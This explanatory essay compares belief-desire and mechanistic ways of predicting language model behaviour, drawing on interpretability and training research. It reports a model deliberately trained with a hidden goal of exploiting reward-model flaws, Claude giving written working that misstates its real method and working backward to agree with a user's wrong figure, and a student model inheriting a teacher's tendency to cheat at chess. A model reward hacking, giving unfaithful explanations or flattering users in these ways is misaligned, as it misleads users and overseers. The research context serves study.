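Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the rhyme, including "like", which sets up the comparison. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

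To test this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, and the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the added word, usually changing the rest of the line to fit.

A forecaster who reasons from the model's beliefs and desires would expect a line that rhymes and makes sense, and might well guess "rabbit" from the carrot. But an improvising model could produce the same line, so the finished poem is little evidence of a plan. If the model chose its rhyme in advance, changing that choice should change the line leading up to it, and the experiment confirmed that it does.

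Someone who knows the circuit can also read the features on the line break to predict the likely last word before the model writes any of the line, and can tell that an intervention has to be made there, because changing the same features at other tokens had no effect. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their set of features missed some plans.

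*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) extends the result from rhymes to programming. When a model writes a program line by line, each line carries out a smaller goal. The researchers could read the next goal from the activations about 60% of the time by the end of the previous line. Their readout score was above 0.9 three tokens before the model started on that goal. The state representing the goal stayed active until the model had carried it out, then faded. The paper compares this to findings in psychology that people keep an intention highly active until they have acted on it.

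### Adding 36 and 59

Claude's method of addition is harder to guess from a mental description. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude adds 36 and 59 through several calculations running in parallel. Features for approximate size combine a number near 36 with one near 60 and promote a total near 92. Other features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promote a total ending in 5. Together they produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

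When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training text, while a separate part of its training produced the circuit that does the adding.

The prediction that Claude believes 36 + 59 = 95, and will say so, is still correct. But it is a mistake to treat the model's explanation as evidence of how it reached the answer. The method it describes and the one it uses would lead to different errors. People who forget to carry get a total that is ten too low, and only in sums that require carrying. A model that combines an estimate of the total with a last digit could be ten too low or ten too high, most likely when the estimate falls about midway between two numbers with that last digit.

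Ameisen and colleagues' interventions mostly fit the circuit. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column and kept the tens digit. But when they suppressed the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. Someone using the circuit could predict that the last digit would change and the approximate size would not, but could not always predict the new digit.

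The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also appeared in text with no addition problem. In one citation, the model had to give the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's answer to 1998. Someone who knew only Claude's beliefs about arithmetic and journals would have had no reason to expect the same change to disrupt both.

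Claude's written working was also misleading on a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude cannot calculate that cosine directly, but the user had said in the prompt that they got 4. Claude gave 0.8 as the cosine, and the graph indicates that it worked backward by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, its working consistently led to those. On a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. A forecaster could also have expected this by assuming that the model wants to agree with the user and doesn't know the cosine, but not by trusting the written working.

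Despite these examples, models may be able to report some of their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers injected the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. In some conditions, models detected the injection and correctly named the concept. A model might therefore be able to report an active concept but not the method it uses to add numbers.

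### An answer the model doesn't have

Claude normally declines to guess about people it has no information on. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and said it couldn't find a definite record of him. The graph suggests that Claude declines by default. Features linked to the assistant's role activate a group of "can't answer" features in any conversation with a user. When a prompt names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress that group and the model answers.

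The researchers then asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, which partly suppressed Claude's tendency to decline. Claude declined when the researchers strongly suppressed those features. Activating them in the Batkin prompt made Claude invent a sport for him.

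It is unclear what a belief-desire account should have predicted here. A truthful assistant that realizes it doesn't know should say so, as Claude did when asked about a less famous researcher. Afterward, an observer could say that Claude falsely believes Karpathy wrote the paper, that it is bluffing, or that it wrongly thinks it knows one of his papers. These explanations lead to different predictions. For instance, if Claude had the false belief, it should also name Karpathy when asked who wrote the paper. The circuit best fits the third explanation, if "thinks it knows" means only that a familiar name has activated the signal for a known answer.

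Someone who knows the circuit can also predict which questions are most likely to produce invented answers. Such answers should be common when the model recognizes a name but lacks the detail requested, and less common when the name is unfamiliar. Someone who expected the model to invent more when it knew less would predict the opposite.

However, the circuit is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer questions about Michael Jordan, as the diagram suggests it should. Many of the interventions also produced interesting effects only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity.

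### A goal that training put there

None of these cases tests a desire directly. Lindsey and colleagues came closer with a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model had read documents about supposed flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the language model for exploiting some of these flaws, but it began to exploit others too, such as a supposed bias toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A forecaster who attributed to the model a general desire to please reward models, and beliefs about what they score highly, would have predicted this.

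Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing the flaws that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, whatever the user asked. Without the conversation format, it was active for only one of the same 100 prompts. Suppressing this feature and related ones lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%, which supports attributing a single goal to the model.

The chocolate example worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but mostly through pathways that did not involve the features for the flaws. Training seems to have added a separate habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. But suppressing the features for the flaws still changed the answer to "vegetables", so a pathway that looked weak in the graph was enough to decide the answer.

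### Could these states be intentions?

The philosopher Iwan Williams has examined whether internal states like the "rabbit" features are intentions. Williams explains the test in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, drawing partly on Bratman's work. Human intentions typically have five properties:

- **Directive function:** they change the world to fit their content. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should give up the belief if the fridge is empty, while someone who intends to put beer there should go and get some.
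- **Distance in time:** they can concern something far in the future.
- **Abstraction:** they can leave details open, as an intention to find a well-paid job does.
- **Commitment:** they settle on one option, and people don't reconsider them without a reason.
- **Planning:** they lead to further intentions about how to achieve the goal and rule out conflicting ones.

Williams applies the test to features that promote a particular output, such as "rabbit", and to function vectors. Researchers build a function vector from the attention components that matter most for a task. For example, a model given pairs of opposites followed by "up" outputs "down". If researchers extract the function vector from these prompts and add it while the model processes the single word "common", the model outputs "rare".

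Both kinds of state direct what the model writes. Williams adds that a base model's states might not have directive functions in a richer sense of "function", in which a heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts survived by doing so. This is because next-token training selects only for prediction. Training in which the model generates its own text could provide such functions. Ward (2026) proposes a different standard, on which directive representations help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome despite varying conditions. The poems provide some evidence that the model's states meet this standard, since the model reached the added word from many different first lines.

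Williams considers the evidence for abstraction and distance in time fairly strong. Friedman and Duede report that both kinds of state can concern tokens at least ten positions ahead, although a person's plan to retire looks much further ahead. Later work weakens the case for abstraction. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors from open-ended questions are almost perpendicular to those for the same concept from multiple-choice questions. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word would normally have the same intention in both formats. Opiełka and colleagues also identified other vectors that represent the concept more stably.

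Commitment is the most doubtful of the five. Even when a model has settled on one rhyme, an alternative such as "habit" can still influence what it writes. Williams concludes that the states resemble intentions in many ways but differ from human intentions in important ones.

Friedman and Duede reply that people, too, often carry out a plan in a way that makes it easy to switch to a Plan B, so the influence of an alternative need not show a lack of commitment. This is a good reply if "habit" serves as a fallback. But people usually turn to a fallback when the first plan runs into trouble, whereas "habit" might be just one of several candidates for the last word of the line.

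An experiment could help tell these apart. A researcher could suppress the "habit" features at the line break in some runs and leave them alone in others. In every run, after the model had started its line, the researcher would insert words that prevent the line from ending in "rabbit". If "habit" was a fallback, the model should switch to it more often when its features were left alone.

Commitment also requires stability over time, and the evidence for that is mixed. The goals in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* remained active until the model had carried them out. But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to be active only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. The "rabbit" features were also active only at the line break. The model can still use this information later because its attention layers can retrieve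 it from those earlier tokens, much as a person can follow a shopping list without keeping it in mind. This doesn't show whether the model would keep its plan if given a weak reason to change it. A researcher could test that by adding mild pressure toward another rhyme partway through the line.

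## Behaviors that training and architecture predict and belief talk misses

Researchers had to trace a circuit inside Claude to find out how it adds 36 and 59, because nobody could have worked that out from Claude's beliefs about arithmetic. Other odd behaviors take less work to explain. In the four cases below, facts about how developers trained the model, or how the software splits text into tokens, lead to different predictions than the assumption that the model is a rational agent. In most of these cases, though, researchers saw the behavior first and explained it afterward.

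### Answers that are hard because they are improbable

A simple cipher replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, so "how" becomes "ubj". Someone who watches a person decode one message will conclude that the person knows the rule, and will expect them to do about as well on the next message, whatever it says. Someone who reasons the same way about a language model will predict that its accuracy doesn't depend on how ordinary the message is.

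McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that it would, because models learn by predicting the next word of internet text. In effect, a model looks for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' theorem, this is the output that maximizes

P(input given output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits, so the first factor should be zero for all the others, and the second should make no difference. But a trained network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right sentence gets 0.9 for fit and a wrong one gets 0.01, but the wrong one is a thousand times as common. The products are then 0.9 and 10 in relative terms, so the wrong sentence gets about 92% of the probability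 shared between the two. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

To test this, they took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result to get sentences that were less probable still. They also compared common tasks with rare ones of equal difficulty. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

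| Task | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a sentence in the cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | The version of the game | 42% | 23% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. When the cipher used a shift of twelve instead of thirteen, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A shift of twelve is no harder to undo than one of thirteen, but thirteen is over a hundred times as common online, where people use it to hide spoilers.

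McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the training task before testing them on eleven tasks. They also made the riskier prediction that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the answer. However, they predicted only which of two cases would be harder, not by how much, and did not account for post-training.

These scores are out of date. In 2024, McCoy and several co-authors tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it also needed less reasoning in those cases. Anyone forecasting a reasoning model's behavior should therefore look for the effect in the length of its reasoning as well as in its errors.

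### Facts learned in one direction

"Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" and "The director of *A Journey Through Time* was Daphne Barrington" express the same belief. A forecaster who attributes that belief to a model will therefore expect it to answer both "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" and "What did Daphne Barrington direct?"

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on a statement in one order did not learn it in reverse. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how the researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions of them, then paired these at random so that prior knowledge could not help. They trained models on sentences that always put the name first, or always put it last. When a prompt reversed the order, the right completion was no more likely than a random one. Models can reverse a sentence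 that is in their prompt, so the failure concerns what they retain from training.

The design-level explanation is that next-token training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the description more probable after the name, but does nothing to make the name more probable after the description. If this is right, a different training task should give a different result. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in a text. On one reversed task, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama never was. A modified training method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions.

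Someone could have predicted the reversal curse from the training objective, but two of Berglund's co-authors found it while working on another paper. The changes to training were a fairer test of the explanation, because the researchers had to choose them before seeing their effect.

The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show how often current models fail in this way, but they do suggest where to look for failures. Golovneva and colleagues argue that training on trillions of tokens does not remove the problem, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. The training data will probably contain a famous fact in both orders but an obscure one in only one order. A reasoning model may also work around the problem by listing likely directors and checking each against what it learned in training, provided the right name is on the list.

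### Letters inside tokens

Chatbots became well known for miscounting letters in words, such as the Rs in "strawberry", though a model that can spell the word and count to three should be able to answer correctly. The usual explanation is that a model receives tokens rather than letters, and a token for "berry" doesn't show that the word contains two Rs.

This explanation is too simple. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, and both models spelled more than 99% of them correctly. The models had evidently learned which letters their tokens contain. They had trouble using this information to count letters without first writing them out. The probability of the answer also affected their accuracy. GPT-4 correctly answered "30" for a string of 30 letters but gave the same answer for a string of 29, and 30 is more common than 29 in ordinary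 text.

At least one recent model was still bad at counting letters. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, lists of eleven to thirteen words and asked it to reply with only the number of times a given letter appeared. It was right 27.3% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing. A copy trained on 39,600 examples scored 97.6% with the same tokens, so splitting text into tokens makes letter counting hard to learn from ordinary text, but not impossible. A possible remedy is for the model to spell out the words before counting, which turns the letters into separate tokens.

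Some tokens cause stranger failures. Developers may choose the list of tokens using one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection but nearly absent from the second gets its own token, but training hardly adjusts the numbers that represent it. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found several such tokens, including the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp". When asked to repeat it, an OpenAI model wrote "distribute" instead. Belief talk gives no reason to expect this, since people can repeat a word they don't understand.

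The explanation again came after the behavior was found, but researchers could then use it to make predictions. If a lack of training is the cause, they should be able to find other troublesome tokens by looking for ones whose numbers barely changed during training. Sander Land and Max Bartolo used this idea in 2024 to find such tokens automatically in many models. Developers can remove particular cases by changing the token list or the training text, so the examples from 2023 are weak evidence about a current model, but the search method still applies.

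### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues explain the procedure in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). A "teacher" model is told that it loves owls and asked to continue lists of numbers such as "192, 437, 362". Software discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model as the teacher, then trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl.

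Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, and one student then named the cat in 87% of its answers. A sensible forecast based on beliefs and desires would miss this, because the lists give the student no evidence about cats and no reason to like them. They had trained this student with low-rank adaptation, a method that takes little compute and lets the model change in only a few directions. A student trained on the same lists without that restriction named the cat only 3% of the time.

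Mental vocabulary becomes useful again once the student has the preference. Students also mention their animal when answering everyday requests, such as for a short story, which someone who says that the student likes cats could predict. But the preference can depend on a seemingly irrelevant part of the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, under a standard instruction that begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals with this instruction and in 12.9% without it, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Saying that the student likes wolves wouldn't predict this drop, because a person's liking for wolves doesn't depend on being told their own name.

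### Why matching outputs can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer should occur when a teacher and a student start with the same parameters and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change to them. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the central step. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs change by JΔ. A student that trains to match those outputs takes a step

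δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number. To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖².

A square cannot be negative, so if the teacher's change affected these outputs at all, the student moves partly in the same direction, whatever the outputs are about. If the teacher's change was a small training step toward a preference for owls, the student's step will also tend to increase its preference for owls.

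An invented model with two parameters shows how this works. The first parameter controls how much the model likes owls. Raising it by 1 also raises the model's score for the number 437 by 1, while raising the second parameter by 1 raises that score by 2. Training the teacher to like owls raises its first parameter by 3, so its score for 437 rises by 3. The student is trained only to correct its score for 437, which is 3 too low. This training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the score. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second parameter rises by 0.6 and the first by 0.3, so the student likes owls a little more.

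In a student with a different starting point, raising the first parameter might lower the score for 437. The same training would then reduce that parameter by 0.3, and the student's preference for owls would weaken.

The proof covers one small training step, while real training takes many. Zhang and Chen point out that the argument can fail if the teacher has moved far from the starting point, because the relation between parameters and outputs changes along the way. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a whole training run, using a small network that reads handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same parameters as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.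 It could then identify 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

On about 78% of steps, the student's updates pointed in the direction that improves digit recognition, though only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small push the theorem identifies causes the transfer in this network. The evidence is weaker for language models, which are far larger and in most of these experiments learn from chosen numbers instead of the teacher's exact outputs.

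### Is a shared starting point necessary?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between certain unrelated models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Together with the theorem, this suggested that transfer requires a shared starting point. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* proposed that this is because the student must share the teacher's internal structures linking a preference to particular changes in the numbers, and only models that start out very similar will develop the same structures.

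Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared start is not necessary. They found transfer between small models that differed in starting parameters, training text, size, and architecture. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to models that share a start and guarantees that they will pass on a trait under certain conditions.

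The effect was still much stronger when teacher and student started from the same model. Tang and colleagues looked at the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison student. Among the Pythia research models, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, 6.0 points when they shared only their starting parameters, and 0.8 points when they shared neither starting parameters nor the order of their training data. But pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its number lists.

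Tang and colleagues also studied how the number lists transmit the preference. They made artificial lists that matched how often the teacher used each number but not the order. In Pythia models, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal came from the teacher using certain numbers slightly more often. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%.

Skills and bad habits can pass from model to model in this way, as well as favorite animals. Dubiński and colleagues took a teacher model that had learned to count letters and trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, a student trained only on number lists from a teacher prone to cheating at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Someone predicting the students'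 behavior by reading their training data would have missed both changes.

### Limits of perception and memory

A defender of belief talk can reply that these cases only reveal limits of perception and memory, which people have too. Someone fooled by a visual illusion still has beliefs and desires. McCoy and colleagues similarly compare the quirks of models to the blind spot in human vision, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

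Anyone who knows where the optic nerve leaves the eye can predict where a dot will fall in a person's blind spot and disappear. The person will then believe that nothing is there and act accordingly. A list of tokens can support similar predictions about a language model. Suppose a forecaster treats the model as an agent that wants to count letters but receives whole tokens. This agent should do better when it can spell the words out first, and if it is aware of its limits, it should choose to do so without being told. Both predictions can be tested, and belief talk helps to produce them, but they depend on knowing how the software splits text, which comes from the design stance.

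A mental-state explanation has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "It can't see the letters" predicts that models will spell badly, but they spell almost perfectly. Similarly, if GPT-4 decodes ciphers badly because it misreads them, improbable input should hurt its accuracy at least as much as an improbable answer does. In the cipher tests, the probability of the answer mattered more, and for GPT-3.5 the probability of the input made no significant difference. GPT-4's errors look more like slips of habit, as when someone sets off for work and drives to their old office. This comparison correctly predicts that mistakes will tend toward more familiar sentences, but a forecaster has to know what was in the model's training text to know which sentences are familiar to it.

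An analogy with human memory explains the reversal curse somewhat better. People who can recite the alphabet often hesitate when asked which letter comes before Q, and they can recognize many things that they cannot recall. A forecaster using this analogy would predict that a model does better when the question offers the right answer as an option. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports that models could answer multiple-choice questions containing both the name and the description, but only if the name had come first in training. The forecaster would not have expected that exception, and would also have expected a model that had learned a fact well to do better than chance in the other direction, which the models in the original experiment did not.

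In subliminal learning, the student picks up something that a person would miss, so a limitation of the student can't explain the result. Saying that the student unconsciously absorbed the teacher's taste restates the result without predicting which teachers will influence which students, or how strongly. The best evidence on that question concerns parameters, training methods and amounts of data.

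### Explanations that arrive after the result

Design-level accounts face a similar complaint. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers describe in detail how a model behaves after training but rarely say beforehand what they expect it to do. One exception is scaling laws, which use a model's size and the computing power used to train it to predict how well it will predict text. Another is work on which passages models memorize. Researchers expected models to be more likely to memorize text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found no effect, but later work with better methods confirmed it.

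Research on subliminal learning shows how persuasive an explanation can be when the result is already known. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of low-rank adaptation. They found it strongest when that method allowed a moderate number of directions of change, weaker with fewer or more, and absent in ordinary training. They suggested that only certain settings lead a model to a solution that ties the teacher's numbers to its preference. Feng and colleagues found that this pattern came from using the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every setting. When they chose the best rate for each setting, transfer was strongest with the fewest directions. With 500,000 lists of numbers, ordinary training also passed on the preference strongly.

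In the same month, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that transfer requires an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, and described a mechanism that would explain why. Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues then both obtained transfer without such an optimizer. It is therefore not required, though the mechanism may well explain why transfer is harder without one.

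Blank and colleagues also made a more useful prediction, about which animal preferences a student would acquire. For each of sixteen animals, they measured how an instruction to love that animal shifted the model's activations, then used that shift to steer an untrained model. The more often steering made the model name the animal, the more often a student acquired the preference, with a correlation of 0.752. For four animals, steering had no effect and the student did not acquire the preference. Tang and colleagues found a similar association in Pythia, but they could no longer detect it after controlling for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal, which they could measure from its answers alone. That measure also has limits, because in their experiments with full probabilities, teachers with similar preferences sometimes passed them on to very different degrees.

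The clearest forecast from training itself comes from *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note from November 2026. Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of truly random numbers, without a teacher. They calculated how much learning to predict each number would push a model toward naming, say, the elephant as its favorite animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists, skipping some of the numbers according to this calculation, and its stated favorite changed. They are unsure why the method works. The most effective numbers differed between models, even between two trained by the same recipe with different random starting points or orders of data, so knowing the recipe was not enough to choose the numbers.

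## Predicting success on unfamiliar inputs from internals

A strict test of a mechanistic account is to study a model on familiar inputs and then predict how it will handle out-of-distribution inputs. Most mechanistic experiments don't do this. With attribution graphs, for example, researchers predicted the effect of switching a feature off, not how the model would answer a new kind of question.

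### Checking whether a model still uses its usual method

If researchers know how a model solves a task, they can check whether it still uses that method on an unfamiliar prompt, and expect a mistake if it doesn't. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, mainly on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

One of Huang and colleagues' five tasks is to determine whether a price falls within a range. For example, the model might be given a price of 5 dollars and a range of 2 to 8 dollars. Earlier research had found that a language model checks the price against the lower and upper limits separately and answers "yes" if it passes both checks. Huang and colleagues call the results of these checks causal variables, because the answer depends on them.

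They first had to find where Llama stores each variable. They searched for directions in activation space along which they could swap information between two prompts and change the answer as the two-check account predicts. If h₁ is the activation for one prompt and h₂ the activation for another, the swap gives

h′ = (I − QᵀQ)h₁ + QᵀQh₂.

Here QᵀQ picks out the part of an activation that lies along the chosen directions, and I − QᵀQ picks out the rest. The result is the first activation with one variable replaced. The search worked best in layers 8 to 10 for the lower limit and in layers 11 and 12 for the upper limit.

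Suppose a user now writes "£" instead of the dollar sign and asks whether a £12 item costs between £3 and £9. A researcher copies the upper-limit variable from this prompt into the prompt about the 5-dollar item, which passes both checks. If Llama has checked the upper limit in its usual way, the copied variable means "too expensive", and the answer about the 5-dollar item should change from "yes" to "no". The researcher repeats this with other prompts that Llama answers correctly, and tests the lower limit in the same way. Llama's answer to the £12 question is probably right if the answer changes as expected in nine cases out of ten, while a mistake is more likely if it does so in only four. Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation.

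They compared counterfactual simulation with two methods that require no knowledge of the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. The other is a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the end of the prompt. On familiar price questions, the probe had a higher AUROC than counterfactual simulation, 0.955 against 0.907. When the currency sign changed, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856.

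The other tasks were to name the person in a sentence who receives an object, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues changed each task in two ways, choosing changes that made the model less accurate without changing what it had to do. These are the AUROC scores for four of the ten changes:

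| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recipient: names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Exam questions: a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

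Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. In the task about cities, the researchers took the prompt's two worked examples from the same country. When both examples were Vietnamese cities, the model was almost as accurate as usual, and its confidence predicted its mistakes as well as counterfactual simulation did (AUROC of 0.933 against 0.932). When both were cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Confidence scored at most 0.739, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

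The gains were small where researchers knew little about the mechanism. The exam questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and Huang and colleagues could use only their knowledge of how a model selects one of several listed options. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 against 0.810). The method's practical value is limited because the largest gains came on tasks where a forecaster could work out or look up the right answer. It also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to run again for every prompt that receives a copied variable. Huang and colleagues did not try it on the 70-billion-parameter model on which they tested confidence.

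### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that an internal pattern can be used to predict a model's behavior well even if it does not help produce that behavior. They trained 270 small models to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The strings to accept, such as "(())()", were properly nested and had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The strings to reject, such as "(()(", had unequal numbers. A model could therefore classify all these strings correctly either by counting or by checking the nesting.

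The two rules disagree about "())(()", which has three parentheses of each kind but closes one that was never opened. A string is properly nested if the totals are equal and, at every position j,

o(j) ≥ c(j),

where o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to that point. In "())(()", the third position breaks this rule, because by then the string has one opening parenthesis and two closing ones. Li and colleagues wanted to predict which rule each model would apply to such strings by examining only how it processed familiar ones.

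In some models, an attention head separated the positions that broke the nesting rule from those that didn't. Models with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The attention patterns also improved on predictions based only on a model's size and training settings.

The researchers then removed these patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. One kind of head had always attended more to the positions that broke the rule. Models with this kind became worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, as expected if the head helped. But most of the models with a telltale head had only a second kind, whose preference depended on how the string ended. These models became better at applying the nesting rule when the patterns were removed. Their heads had therefore been interfering with the rule, even though having such heads predicted that a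 model would apply it. Similarly, the number of fire engines outside a building predicts how much damage a fire will do, even though the crews reduce the damage.

Li and colleagues also trained 79 models to turn statements into questions. Again, an attention pattern predicted which of two grammatical rules a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, but removing the pattern barely changed the model's behavior.

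Some of the models trained on parentheses followed neither rule on new strings. These models, which had a single layer, accepted any new string that began with an opening parenthesis. Tests on familiar strings would not have revealed this behavior, because the models were almost perfect on them. Li and colleagues suspect that the behavior was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on.

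### Does a good forecast need the true mechanism?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal how it will behave. Li and colleagues' results are a counterexample to this as a general claim, although they predicted which of many models would follow a rule, rather than which of a single model's answers would be right, as Huang and colleagues did. To learn that a certain head is correlated with the nesting rule, a researcher needs many models trained on the same task and has to observe how at least some of them handle the new strings. Someone trying to predict one commercial assistant rarely has anything comparable.

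A variable that influences the answer won't necessarily predict mistakes well either. Huang and colleagues found that some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly even when its answer was wrong.

An intervention's effect on familiar inputs can also be a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on new strings were substantial. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24.

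These findings weaken Fodor's argument that the success of belief talk is evidence for inner states that cause behavior. If a forecast can succeed by relying on a pattern that works against the behavior, the success of forecasts like Smolin and Wilder's does not show that a matching inner state produced the decisions. Fodor could reply that the attention patterns are traces of some other structure that applies the nesting rule, and Li and colleagues also describe them as traces. On that reading, a good forecast has to use something reliably connected to the mechanism, but it doesn't have to describe the mechanism itself.

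Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning they judge a theory by its predictions, whether or not the things it mentions exist. By that standard, an eliminativist cannot dismiss belief-based forecasts just because they don't identify the parts that produce a decision.

### Whether a model uses the same circuit throughout

Another way to judge how far a model's ability extends is to see whether it solves different versions of a task in the same way. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured this without deciding in advance which parts belong to a circuit. For each connection e inside a model, Sun calculated

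c(e) = average change in performance when e is removed.

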